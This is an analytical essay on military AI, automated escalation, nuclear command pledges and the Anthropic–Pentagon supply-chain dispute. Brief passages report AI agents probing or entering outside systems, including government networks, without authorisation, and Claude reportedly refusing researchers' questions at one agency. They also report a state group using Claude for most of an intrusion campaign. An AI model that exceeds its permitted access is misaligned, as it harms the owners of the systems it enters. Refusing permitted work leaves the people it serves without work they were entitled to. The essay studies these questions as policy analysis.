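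The volume of data creates a slower version of the same problem. A hundred drones that each film for 20 hours a day produce 2,000 hours of video daily, which would take 250 analysts on eight-hour shifts to watch once. Without software, most of the video would go unwatched. The argument for automation is that a system with a known error rate is better than no response at all.

The best-known objection comes from the computer scientist David Parnas. In the 1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles, relied on automation because people would have been too slow. Parnas resigned from its panel on computing, for reasons Jon Lindsay sets out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. The programmers would have had to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack.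 Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and Parnas mentioned programmers who travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to do this. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

The speed that makes automation necessary also leaves people no time to correct it. Smaller missile defences have since worked better than this might suggest, partly because countries such as Israel have had years of real rocket attacks to learn from. Nobody has comparable experience of a large nuclear attack, so Parnas's objection still applies to defences against one.

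Buying more software may not end the shortage of analysts. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) cites the military historian Martin van Creveld's observation that armed forces introduced computers to manage a growing amount of information, and that the computers and their networks then greatly increased it. Software can also make the shortage of time worse. If one state's planning software cuts the preparation of a strike from hours to minutes, its rival has less time to react and more reason to automate.

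Few decisions to start a war must be made in seconds. In the border case, the air-defence battery had seconds to react to the drone, but the head of government had until dawn. The need for speed is a good reason to let machines shoot down incoming missiles, as long as they rarely mistake an airliner for a missile. It is a much weaker reason to let them choose a counterattack, which can usually wait until people have established what happened.

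### Threats that nobody can call off

Automation might also make a threat more believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. If an army burns the bridge behind it, an enemy who sees this knows that the army cannot retreat and will have to fight.

Nuclear threats are particularly hard to make credible because carrying them out could be suicidal. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing the territory of a small ally and lose 100 if the defender retaliated with nuclear weapons. The attacker can expect to gain as long as the chance of retaliation is below 10 per cent. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender's president would risk her own cities, its expected result is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, and it attacks. If a machine is 90 per cent likely to retaliate,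 the expected result is 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −80, and it does not attack. The machine deters the attack only if it works and the attacker knows about it and believes nobody can switch it off.

The Soviet system Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is the closest real example. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, kept people involved. Leaders in Moscow could activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to fire command rockets. These would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

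Perimeter does not fit Schelling's argument well, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a threat cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The system became widely known only in 1993, through the American analyst Bruce Blair. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, told Wired in 2009 that it was meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. If they knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they could wait to see whether an alarm was real, which would make a hasty launch less likely. This account rests largely on the memories of people who had worked on the system.

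In 2025, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automating nuclear launch makes threats more credible. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, one on members of Parliament and two on the general public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and made nuclear threats. In some versions the launch system was automated, and in others people kept control. The results supported the prediction, registered in advance, that automation can make such threats more credible and make the other side more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a government with aggressive aims might find automation useful.

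The experiments are good evidence that the idea makes psychological sense, and they are unusual in including politicians. But samples of politicians are small. If 100 members of Parliament were split into two groups of 50, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Participants were also told that the system was automated, but a real government would have to prove that it had no hidden off switch. That is nearly impossible with software, and the government would have strong reasons to keep one.

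The greatest problem with this kind of commitment is that it also applies to mistakes. If the retaliation cannot be called off, no one could dismiss a false alarm as Petrov did in 1983. A machine with a 0.5 per cent chance each year of launching in error has about a 14 per cent chance of doing so over 30 years. If both sides in a crisis bind themselves this way, neither can give in. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin nevertheless proposed an automated response system for the United States, because newer missiles leave a president less time to decide. Missile submarines solve most of that problem more safely, since they can survive a first strike and let people decide hours later. They do less than an automated system to make a suicidal threat believable, but it is probably not worth making a threat that only a machine would carry out.

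### Casualties, blame and contracts

Leaders who send machines instead of soldiers have fewer deaths to explain. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde trace how the promise of quicker victories and fewer casualties made precision weapons popular. These made up 8 per cent of the munitions that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War, 29 per cent of NATO's in Kosovo and 68 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Governments have good reason to protect their soldiers' lives. The danger is that they may use force more readily when war affects voters less. Sending machines also saves fewer lives once the enemy has similar weapons. Drones have spared some Ukrainian and Russian soldiers dangerous tasks, but both armies have still suffered enormous losses.

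Automation can also spread blame. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde borrow the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that shifts responsibility from people to a technology or procedure. After the Minab strike, for example, staff could blame the software, and Palantir could blame the data. This may make risky software attractive to officials, but there is little direct evidence that anyone has bought a military system for that reason.

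The commercial incentives are easier to document. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and that December it partnered with the weapons company Anduril on air defence. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons, citing the global competition for leadership in AI. Erskine and Miller argue that such companies are helping to create the race they describe. In their best example, OpenAI told the US government that the race was "effectively over" if American companies could not train models on copyrighted material while Chinese companies could. A company that wants looser copyright rules gains if officials see its business as a matter of national survival.

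The companies' warnings still have a basis, since China is buying military AI. Commerce cannot be the main cause of adoption everywhere, because the Soviet Union built Perimeter without any private companies. Company lobbying probably explains more about how quickly governments buy, and from whom, than about why they want the systems.

### Warnings from Beijing and Washington

Chinese defence experts share many of their American counterparts' worries. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts complained about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and some feared that AI would escalate conflicts in ways that commanders could not control. They mostly treated these as problems to solve on the way to using the technology. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations arms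 talks, the Chinese government also warned of miscalculation and escalation, and urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

China has kept buying military AI in the meantime. In 2025 Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The count does not show how many of the products work or are in use.

The journal articles are weak evidence of what China's leaders think. An engineer who writes that Chinese sensors are inadequate may be asking for a larger budget, and the position paper had a diplomatic purpose. The articles still matter for the second version of the adoption game. If experts on both sides fear escalation, a state that adopts alone may gain less than it appears to, and restraint could be stable if each side believed the other's fear was real. But American officials are more likely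 to notice the 2,857 contracts than the articles expressing concern, and Chinese officials can read Hegseth's memo, so each side may doubt the other's fear.

Unlike the commission's 2021 warning and the Chinese articles, that memo ranks the danger of AI below the danger of delay, though Hegseth acknowledges that AI systems may not do what people intend. He also directs officials to include "any lawful use" in the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. That clause led to an open conflict with one of the military's main suppliers.

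### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supported military use of AI and had put Claude on the government's classified networks, but it refused to drop two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), its chief executive said that Claude must not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. His objection to the weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that they might one day be critical for national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough. He added that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them.

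According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to remove the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the armed forces, not a contractor, should decide how to use a lawful tool. It also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two pieces of evidence for this fear: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its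 terms of use. The second is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, unless Anthropic had only been explaining its terms.

Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and made it formal on 3 March, under two different laws. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that Anthropic would go to court. Anthropic brought two cases, which had opposite results.

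| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the government, by two votes to one |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The department may exclude Claude from its contracts |

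The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The majority in Washington instead attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The department had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but the majority considered this a harmless error. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, too, requires malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that under the majority's reasoning, a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a non-paying customer might also count as a risk.

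Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise of safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also used the race argument against the Pentagon, saying the government could lose access to advanced AI because of the ruling while it competes with China. The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing.

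The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before moving to replace Anthropic's models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that it was fast-tracking the switch to other companies' models. A supplier that insists on limits faces much the same problem as a state that refrains alone, because a competitor can take its place and the military may get the use it wanted anyway.

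The competitors have limits too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July, under which its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". These are close to the exceptions that Anthropic wanted, so the limits may have mattered less than their exact wording or who decides when a use breaks them. The Pentagon could reasonably choose another supplier because it worries about refusals, but the judges disagreed on whether that worry also justifies treating Anthropic as a security risk.

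### Are the gains overstated?

All four arguments assume that the systems bring large military benefits. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, doubt this for most of what happens in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a covered lorry carries a rocket launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes whatever people use with it more valuable, just as a fall in the price of bread raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to increase the need for human judgement.

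They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration, and people to keep the advantage where data are sparse and goals are disputed, as in strategy and command. Where data are plentiful but the judgement is difficult, as in much intelligence work, people and machines should work together. Automation is riskiest when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine then pursues its goal using wrong predictions. Their example is a targeting error. Minab fits it closely, because the aim of hitting Revolutionary Guard sites was clear but the database was years out of date.

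War makes data worse in ways that business does not, because the enemy tries to corrupt them. During the Vietnam War, US forces scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply columns and processed the signals by computer. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde describe the expensive project as mildly successful at best and easy for the enemy to fool. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents of AI-equipped forces to go further and change the kind of war they fight, using disinformation, subversion and attacks on alliances. They think this could make wars longer and less decisive, nearly the opposite of what buyers of AI systems hope for.

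Goldfarb and Lindsay's essay is from 2020, and some of it now looks too cautious. Language models draft plans and legal justifications, which they would have counted at least partly as work for human judgement. The gains also seem real for narrow tasks. In exercises, Maven let a much smaller staff do the same targeting work, and terminal guidance has reportedly raised the hit rates of Ukrainian drones several times over, despite heavy jamming and deception.

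Goldfarb and Lindsay's main point has held up better. In League and Dawson's wargames, the models used nuclear weapons only after someone had given one side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and choosing that goal is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgement. Faster targeting also does not show that a war is achieving its purpose. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde point out that precision strikes in 2003 killed more than 100 civilians but none of the senior Iraqi leaders they were aimed at, and that years of intensive targeting in Afghanistan did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country.

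If the benefits are smaller than governments believe, the lone adopter's payoff of 4 in the first game is too high, and a payoff below 3 would make mutual restraint possible. But governments act on the payoffs they expect, so an imaginary advantage can drive a race as well as a real one. They can correct the mistake only if they measure what the systems achieve. Hegseth's memo calls for measures of "mission impact" alongside measures of how much people use each system, but it makes speed of deployment a focus of the monthly reports on its main projects. A tool that is deployed quickly and used widely could score well on most of these measures without helping to win a war.

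## The argued path from assisted competition to AI-driven war

Some researchers fear that the race for faster systems could end in a war that no government wanted. Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading programs drive prices down sharply within minutes. In a 2018 article for Foreign Policy, he wrote that regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described military exchanges so fast that people would struggle to control escalation.

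Other authors have worked out other parts of the idea. Deeks, and later Erskine and Miller, start from automated self-defence by unmanned vehicles and cyber defences. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), worries about forecasting systems that confirm each other's fears. Together, these versions make an argument with five steps:

1. Rival states use algorithms in peacetime for warning, planning and cyber operations.
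2. The pace of events leads them to authorise some responses in advance.
3. The two sides' systems react to each other in ways that nobody has tested.
4. One side takes an error or an ambiguous act for an attack.
5. Leaders cannot stop the exchange in time.

### Peacetime use and advance authorisation

The United States and China already buy software for warning and planning in peacetime, and rivals routinely break into each other's networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Outside experts complained that the company gave few technical details, so the percentage is hard to check. But automated hacking was already feasible by 2016, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which seven computer systems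 attacked and defended software for hours without human help.

Advance authorisation is older than AI. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave certain commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles rely on a much narrower permission of the same kind. The evidence for advance authorisation in cyber operations is thin. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told Wired in 2014 that the agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that could strike back at the source of a cyberattack without human involvement, but the claim rests on his word.

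A government can let software shoot down a missile above its own ship without letting it attack the base the missile came from. The argument that AI could drive a war depends on governments allowing such attacks, or something close to them, and there is little public evidence that any has. Governments do face pressure to allow them, though. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wondered how his country should respond if a competitor's machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

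### What the trading programs did on 6 May 2010

Nobody has seen two hostile states' automated systems escalate a crisis by reacting to each other, so Scharre and others use the stock market as a substitute case. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the two main US market regulators, is the official account of the market's best-known flash crash.

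Traders were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2.32 pm, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The seller used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using people for part of the work and programs that considered the price.

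The volume rule made the program sell faster as the market got worse. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next would be 1,800. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. If the volume doubled to 40,000 in this way, the target would rise to 3,600. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

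No program had to malfunction for this to happen. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-Mini transactions on that day with those on the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. These firms and other short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing each program on its own would probably have found nothing wrong.

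Deception may also have contributed to the crash. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which misled other traders about where the price was heading. Experts dispute how much he contributed. A state that knew how its rival's warning software worked could try to mislead it in a similar way, perhaps to provoke a response it could then blame on the rival.

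The crash is good evidence that individually sensible programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is weaker evidence about states. Trading programs deal with each other all day and earn money by reacting quickly, whereas two navies' systems would interact less often, and their owners can set them to do nothing. But trading firms can at least learn from years of market records, while rival armed forces keep their software secret from each other, so neither can test how the two systems would interact.

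### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND tried to simulate such an encounter in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Both sides had AI and autonomous systems, whose speed led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. This gives governments a motive to authorise action in advance even when they have plenty of time to decide, because handing over control can itself be a threat, though one that is hard to prove. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain who sees a hostile ship turn away may hold fire, but a program will do so only if its designers have prepared it for that situation, and the crew of the ship turning away cannot know whether they have.

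Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory and recommend games with other scenarios. Their findings on escalation come from a single game about a conventional crisis, which cannot show how often the same thing would happen or whether people in full control would have escalated more slowly. The imagined systems in the game were also well ahead of those in service in 2020, so someone had to assume how they would behave. If organisers assume that machines respond at once and misread signals, fast escalation is likely. League and Dawson faced much the same problem in their games with language models.

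### When a rival takes an error for an attack

Marwala describes a loop in which one state's system estimates a 70 per cent chance of aggression and puts the state's forces in a defensive stance. The rival's system detects the change and treats it as a sign of an imminent attack. Its reaction then seems to confirm the first system's forecast. He calls this "algorithmic anticipation" because both sides respond to predicted intentions rather than to anything the enemy has done.

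People produced a slower version of this loop in the early 1980s, when the KGB's search for signs of war generated more of them. Software would speed up the loop but could also help break it. A forecasting model with a record of its own side's movements can estimate how much of the rival's behaviour is a reaction to them, but without that record it will count the reaction as new evidence of hostile plans.

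Dangerous errors happen between nuclear powers, and so far leaders have handled them. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not fire back. Both accidents happened in fairly calm times, when leaders had little reason to expect an attack, so they are much weaker evidence that leaders would handle such an error safely during a crisis.

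In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probed or entered outside computer systems without authorisation, including government systems. Erskine and Miller had written that January that the danger was leaders handing over responsibility to machines that only seem to reason, rather than AI escaping human control. The incidents do not refute this, because people had given the agents their tasks and their access to computers. But they show a new kind of ambiguous act, in which software can take a hostile-looking step that no official chose.

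A foreign government might find this hard to believe. Suppose State B discovers that an agent from a company in State A has entered its defence ministry's network. B knows that A's spies do such things routinely, so it puts the chance of an accident at 10 per cent. The company then says that it was an accident. If companies admit 80 per cent of real accidents, and A's spies would arrange the same excuse for 20 per cent of their operations, the chance rises to

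(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31, or about 31 per cent.

B should still think espionage is more likely. The company would be more convincing if it warned B before B found the intrusion, and if it handed over logs for B's experts to check. However, the logs might reveal how the model works, which the company and A's government would want to keep secret.

Espionage is also a long way from war. In June 2017 Russia released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine. It spread by itself to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. The American and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the United States then imposed sanctions. An intrusion into a nuclear warning or command system would be more dangerous, because an intruder copying files can look just like one preparing to disable the system. In a crisis,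 a government might have to act before its experts could tell the difference.

Researchers could study such cases before one occurs. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play a committee of the US National Security Council that must recommend a response to a crisis caused by advanced AI. In another version, experts on China or Russia could play those countries' governments to test whether either government would accept the explanation that an AI agent had acted by itself.

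### Twenty moves in ten minutes

Suppose A's and B's systems take turns responding, with one move every 30 seconds, and news of a move takes 10 minutes to reach a leader. Twenty moves pass before she hears about the first. If she needs five minutes to decide and her order takes another minute to arrive, 32 moves pass before the order arrives.

Whether 20 moves amount to a war depends on how strong each one is. If every response is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the twentieth is about 32 times as strong as the first. If every response is 20 per cent weaker, the twentieth has only about 1.4 per cent of the first one's strength, and the exchange has nearly ended before the leader picks up the phone. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when each side's rules require a stronger response than the other side's last move. Limiting what software may do by itself also reduces the danger, since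 20 rounds of radar jamming are far less harmful than 20 rounds of missile fire. An army brigade could not keep up one move every 30 seconds, though cyber defences and drones that are already close to each other could.

The first halt in the 2010 crash was automatic. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. This safeguard takes effect when waiting orders would otherwise push the price too far at once, which for the E-Mini meant more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving them the chance to return. The fund company's program, which had started the trouble, kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were already rising,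 so the pause had worked without anyone repairing the program or switching it off.

Many individual shares kept falling despite the five-second pause, partly because trading firms' own safeguards took their programs out of the market at about the same time, leaving almost no buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for 100,000 dollars. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee praised the pause but thought it might be too short after a major news event.

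Rival states have no comparable way to pause a conflict. The exchange could stop trading in the E-Mini because every order went through its computers and every trader had accepted its rules. No one can see everything two hostile armed forces are doing, let alone halt them both. A hotline carries messages but can't stop weapons. The pause also held up all traders for the same five seconds, whereas a state that stops alone may lose ships to a rival that carries on. Share prices could recover because the companies were worth about as much at three o'clock as they had been half an hour earlier. The sinking of a ship can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

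The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, still wants military leaders to learn from the financial regulators. A state can copy part of their approach without its rival's consent, for example by limiting its systems to three automatic responses before they must wait for a person. If the rival's systems only react to what they detect, the exchange will end after about seven moves instead of 20. If the attacks continue, the state will have lost some time, but its leaders will have better evidence that they face a real attack. This limit would suit cyber defence much better than a ship under missile attack, which cannot safely stop after three interceptors.

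### Which steps have evidence

The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the path. Peacetime use is well documented, and so is advance authorisation for shooting down missiles. The claim about how rival systems would interact is untested and rests on an analogy with markets and an exploratory wargame. Governments have often misread each other, but there is no known case in which AI caused the misreading and war followed. The claim that leaders would be unable to stop an automated exchange is conjecture, because no such exchange between states has happened.

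A chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them, but the more incidents there are, the more likely the whole chain is to occur at least once. In a hypothetical rivalry, each serious encounter carries a 10 per cent chance that the two sides' systems react to each other in an unforeseen way. If they do, one side has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking the result for an attack, and leaders then have a 5 per cent chance of failing to stop the exchange. The risk of war per encounter is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. With 20 such encounters a year, the risk over 30 years is about 26 per cent. Halving each of the three chances reduces it to less than 4 per cent.

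These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the 26 per cent is not an estimate of the danger. The calculation shows that modest safeguards at several steps can together reduce the danger a lot. Review of warnings is often weak, but improving it would help at only one step.

### Is starting a war still a political choice?

Zachary Burdette and co-authors make the main objection in *Six ways AI could cause the next big war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2025. They argue that starting a war remains a political choice. AI may change the conditions under which leaders decide, but leaders still need a reason to fight.

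An incident from June 2019 supports them. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved strikes in response. He called them off shortly before they were due, saying he had learned they might kill 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The incident did not lead to war because Trump did not want one.

The usual reply is that, in inadvertent escalation, the steps each side chooses add up to a war that neither decided to start. In the border case, A may regard its battery's automatic fire as a minor precaution, and B may respond to the loss of its drone with a strike that it also considers limited.

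This reply explains convincingly how shooting can start, but is less convincing about how it becomes a war. Fighting that lasts for weeks needs mobilisation, supplies and new orders, each of which gives leaders a chance to stop. Most flash wars would therefore probably end as brief clashes. The serious exception is an exchange that does enormous damage within minutes, above all a nuclear one, because stopping afterwards would save much less. Even a brief clash can change what leaders want. No Americans had been killed in the incident Trump faced in 2019, and a president whose automated ships had drawn fire that killed 200 sailors would face much more public pressure to retaliate.

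Lindsay adds in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that writers on military AI tend to imagine future weapons being used in present-day wars. Politics may change along with the weapons. Leaders who knew they could not stop their systems might keep them further from a rival's forces.

### Why governments choose to fight

If leaders do choose war, the effect of AI depends on their reasons. The best-known general account of such reasons is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. War takes lives and money, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one.

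Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. If they went to war, A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side would suffer losses worth 15. A can then expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives A more than 45 and less than 75 leaves both better off than a war would.

Fearon's first explanation is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If A has secret software and believes it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it will demand at least 95 − 15 = 80. B still puts A's chance at 60 per cent and will give up at most 60 + 15 = 75, so there is no deal. In general, no deal is possible when the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of the war, which are 30 here.

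AI could make this problem worse because military software is hard for outsiders to observe, and because showing a capability can destroy it. Once A proves it can enter B's network, B will close the gap. AI could also ease the problem by helping each side judge the other's forces correctly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises writers on flash wars for neglecting how better information can help bargaining. That criticism is fair, but better information prevents war only if it brings the two estimates closer together. In the example, A's estimate of 95 per cent may be accurate, but the talks still fail because B does not know that it is.

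*Commitment problems* arise when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning is 60 per cent today, and that new AI systems will raise it to 95 per cent in three years. By then B could expect only 5 − 15 = −10 from a war, so A could demand everything. Nothing would force A to keep a promise not to, so B might attack now, while it can still expect 25 from a war. The problem would be easier to manage if A's chance rose only to 65 per cent, because B could still expect 20 from a later war and A could make up the difference with better terms today.

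The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AI to give one state a large and sudden lead, whether or not they are right. AI could help verify treaty limits on troops or missiles, which are easier to check than limits on software, by searching satellite pictures for violations.

Fearon's last explanation is *indivisible stakes*, such as a holy site that neither side will share. He doubted that this explains many wars, because states can usually offer money or concessions elsewhere. Advanced AI might become such a stake if leaders believed that whoever controlled the best system would permanently dominate all others. Even then, states could share access to it, so the obstacle might be that other states didn't trust the owner to keep sharing. Software could ease other disputes by searching thousands of combinations of land, water rights and payments for one that both sides would accept.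 But a government could still reject a deal that its voters regarded as a betrayal.

This account treats each state as a single actor. A commenter on the online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* objects that this can hide leaders whose interests differ from their country's. Fearon recognized that leaders may gain from a war while others suffer its costs. Unmanned weapons could widen this gap. If each leader felt only 2 of the 15 points of cost, because machines did most of the fighting and the bill came later, the range of deals acceptable to both would shrink from between 45 and 75 to between 58 and 62. A disagreement of five percentage points about who would win could then rule out a settlement.

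## International commitments to human control

Governments have responded to the fear of automated escalation mainly by promising that people will stay in control, but hardly any of these promises are legally binding. Small differences in wording can determine whether a promise covers only the order to fire or also the advice that informs it. The most precise promises concern nuclear weapons.

### What the nuclear pledges cover

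In a 2022 joint statement to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year has almost the same wording and promises a human "in the loop". Erskine and Miller note that the Defense Department repeated this commitment in its 2024 planning guidance and applied it to ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

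Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Suppose satellites report a missile launch. Software confirms the missiles, combines the report with radar data, estimates the chance of an attack and ranks possible responses. The president chooses one, and another program sends the order to the submarines. Under the Biden–Xi wording, only the president's choice must be made by a person. Under the three-power wording, people must also control the warning, the estimate and the transmission, if these count as critical. Petrov's only role in 1983 was to inform the decision, since he had no authority to launch anything. A pledge that covered only the decision would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with a program that passed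 on every alarm.

The wider wording is better, but it is vague. The three governments did not define "critical" in their statement. Human control of a warning system could mean that an officer confirms each alarm before leaders hear of it, or only that officers maintain the software and can switch it off. Congress put a narrower version into law in the defence act for 2025. Under that version, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. The clause does not mention informing those decisions.

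Erskine and Miller also doubt that there will be a single loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and each may use its own AI, so a president could receive several competing AI assessments in a crisis. This seems less worrying than they suggest if the assessments rest on different evidence, because a disagreement would show the president that something was wrong. It would be more dangerous if all 18 organisations used the same model and their assessments agreed.

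### Russia and the other nuclear powers

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the three-power pledge. China partly did so that November. Russia does not appear to have made any comparable promise about AI. Its published doctrine, last revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. On paper, that excludes a machine from the final decision, but it does not restrict what software may do in the warning system. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders covered nuclear risk reduction, but does not list AI among the statement's subjects.

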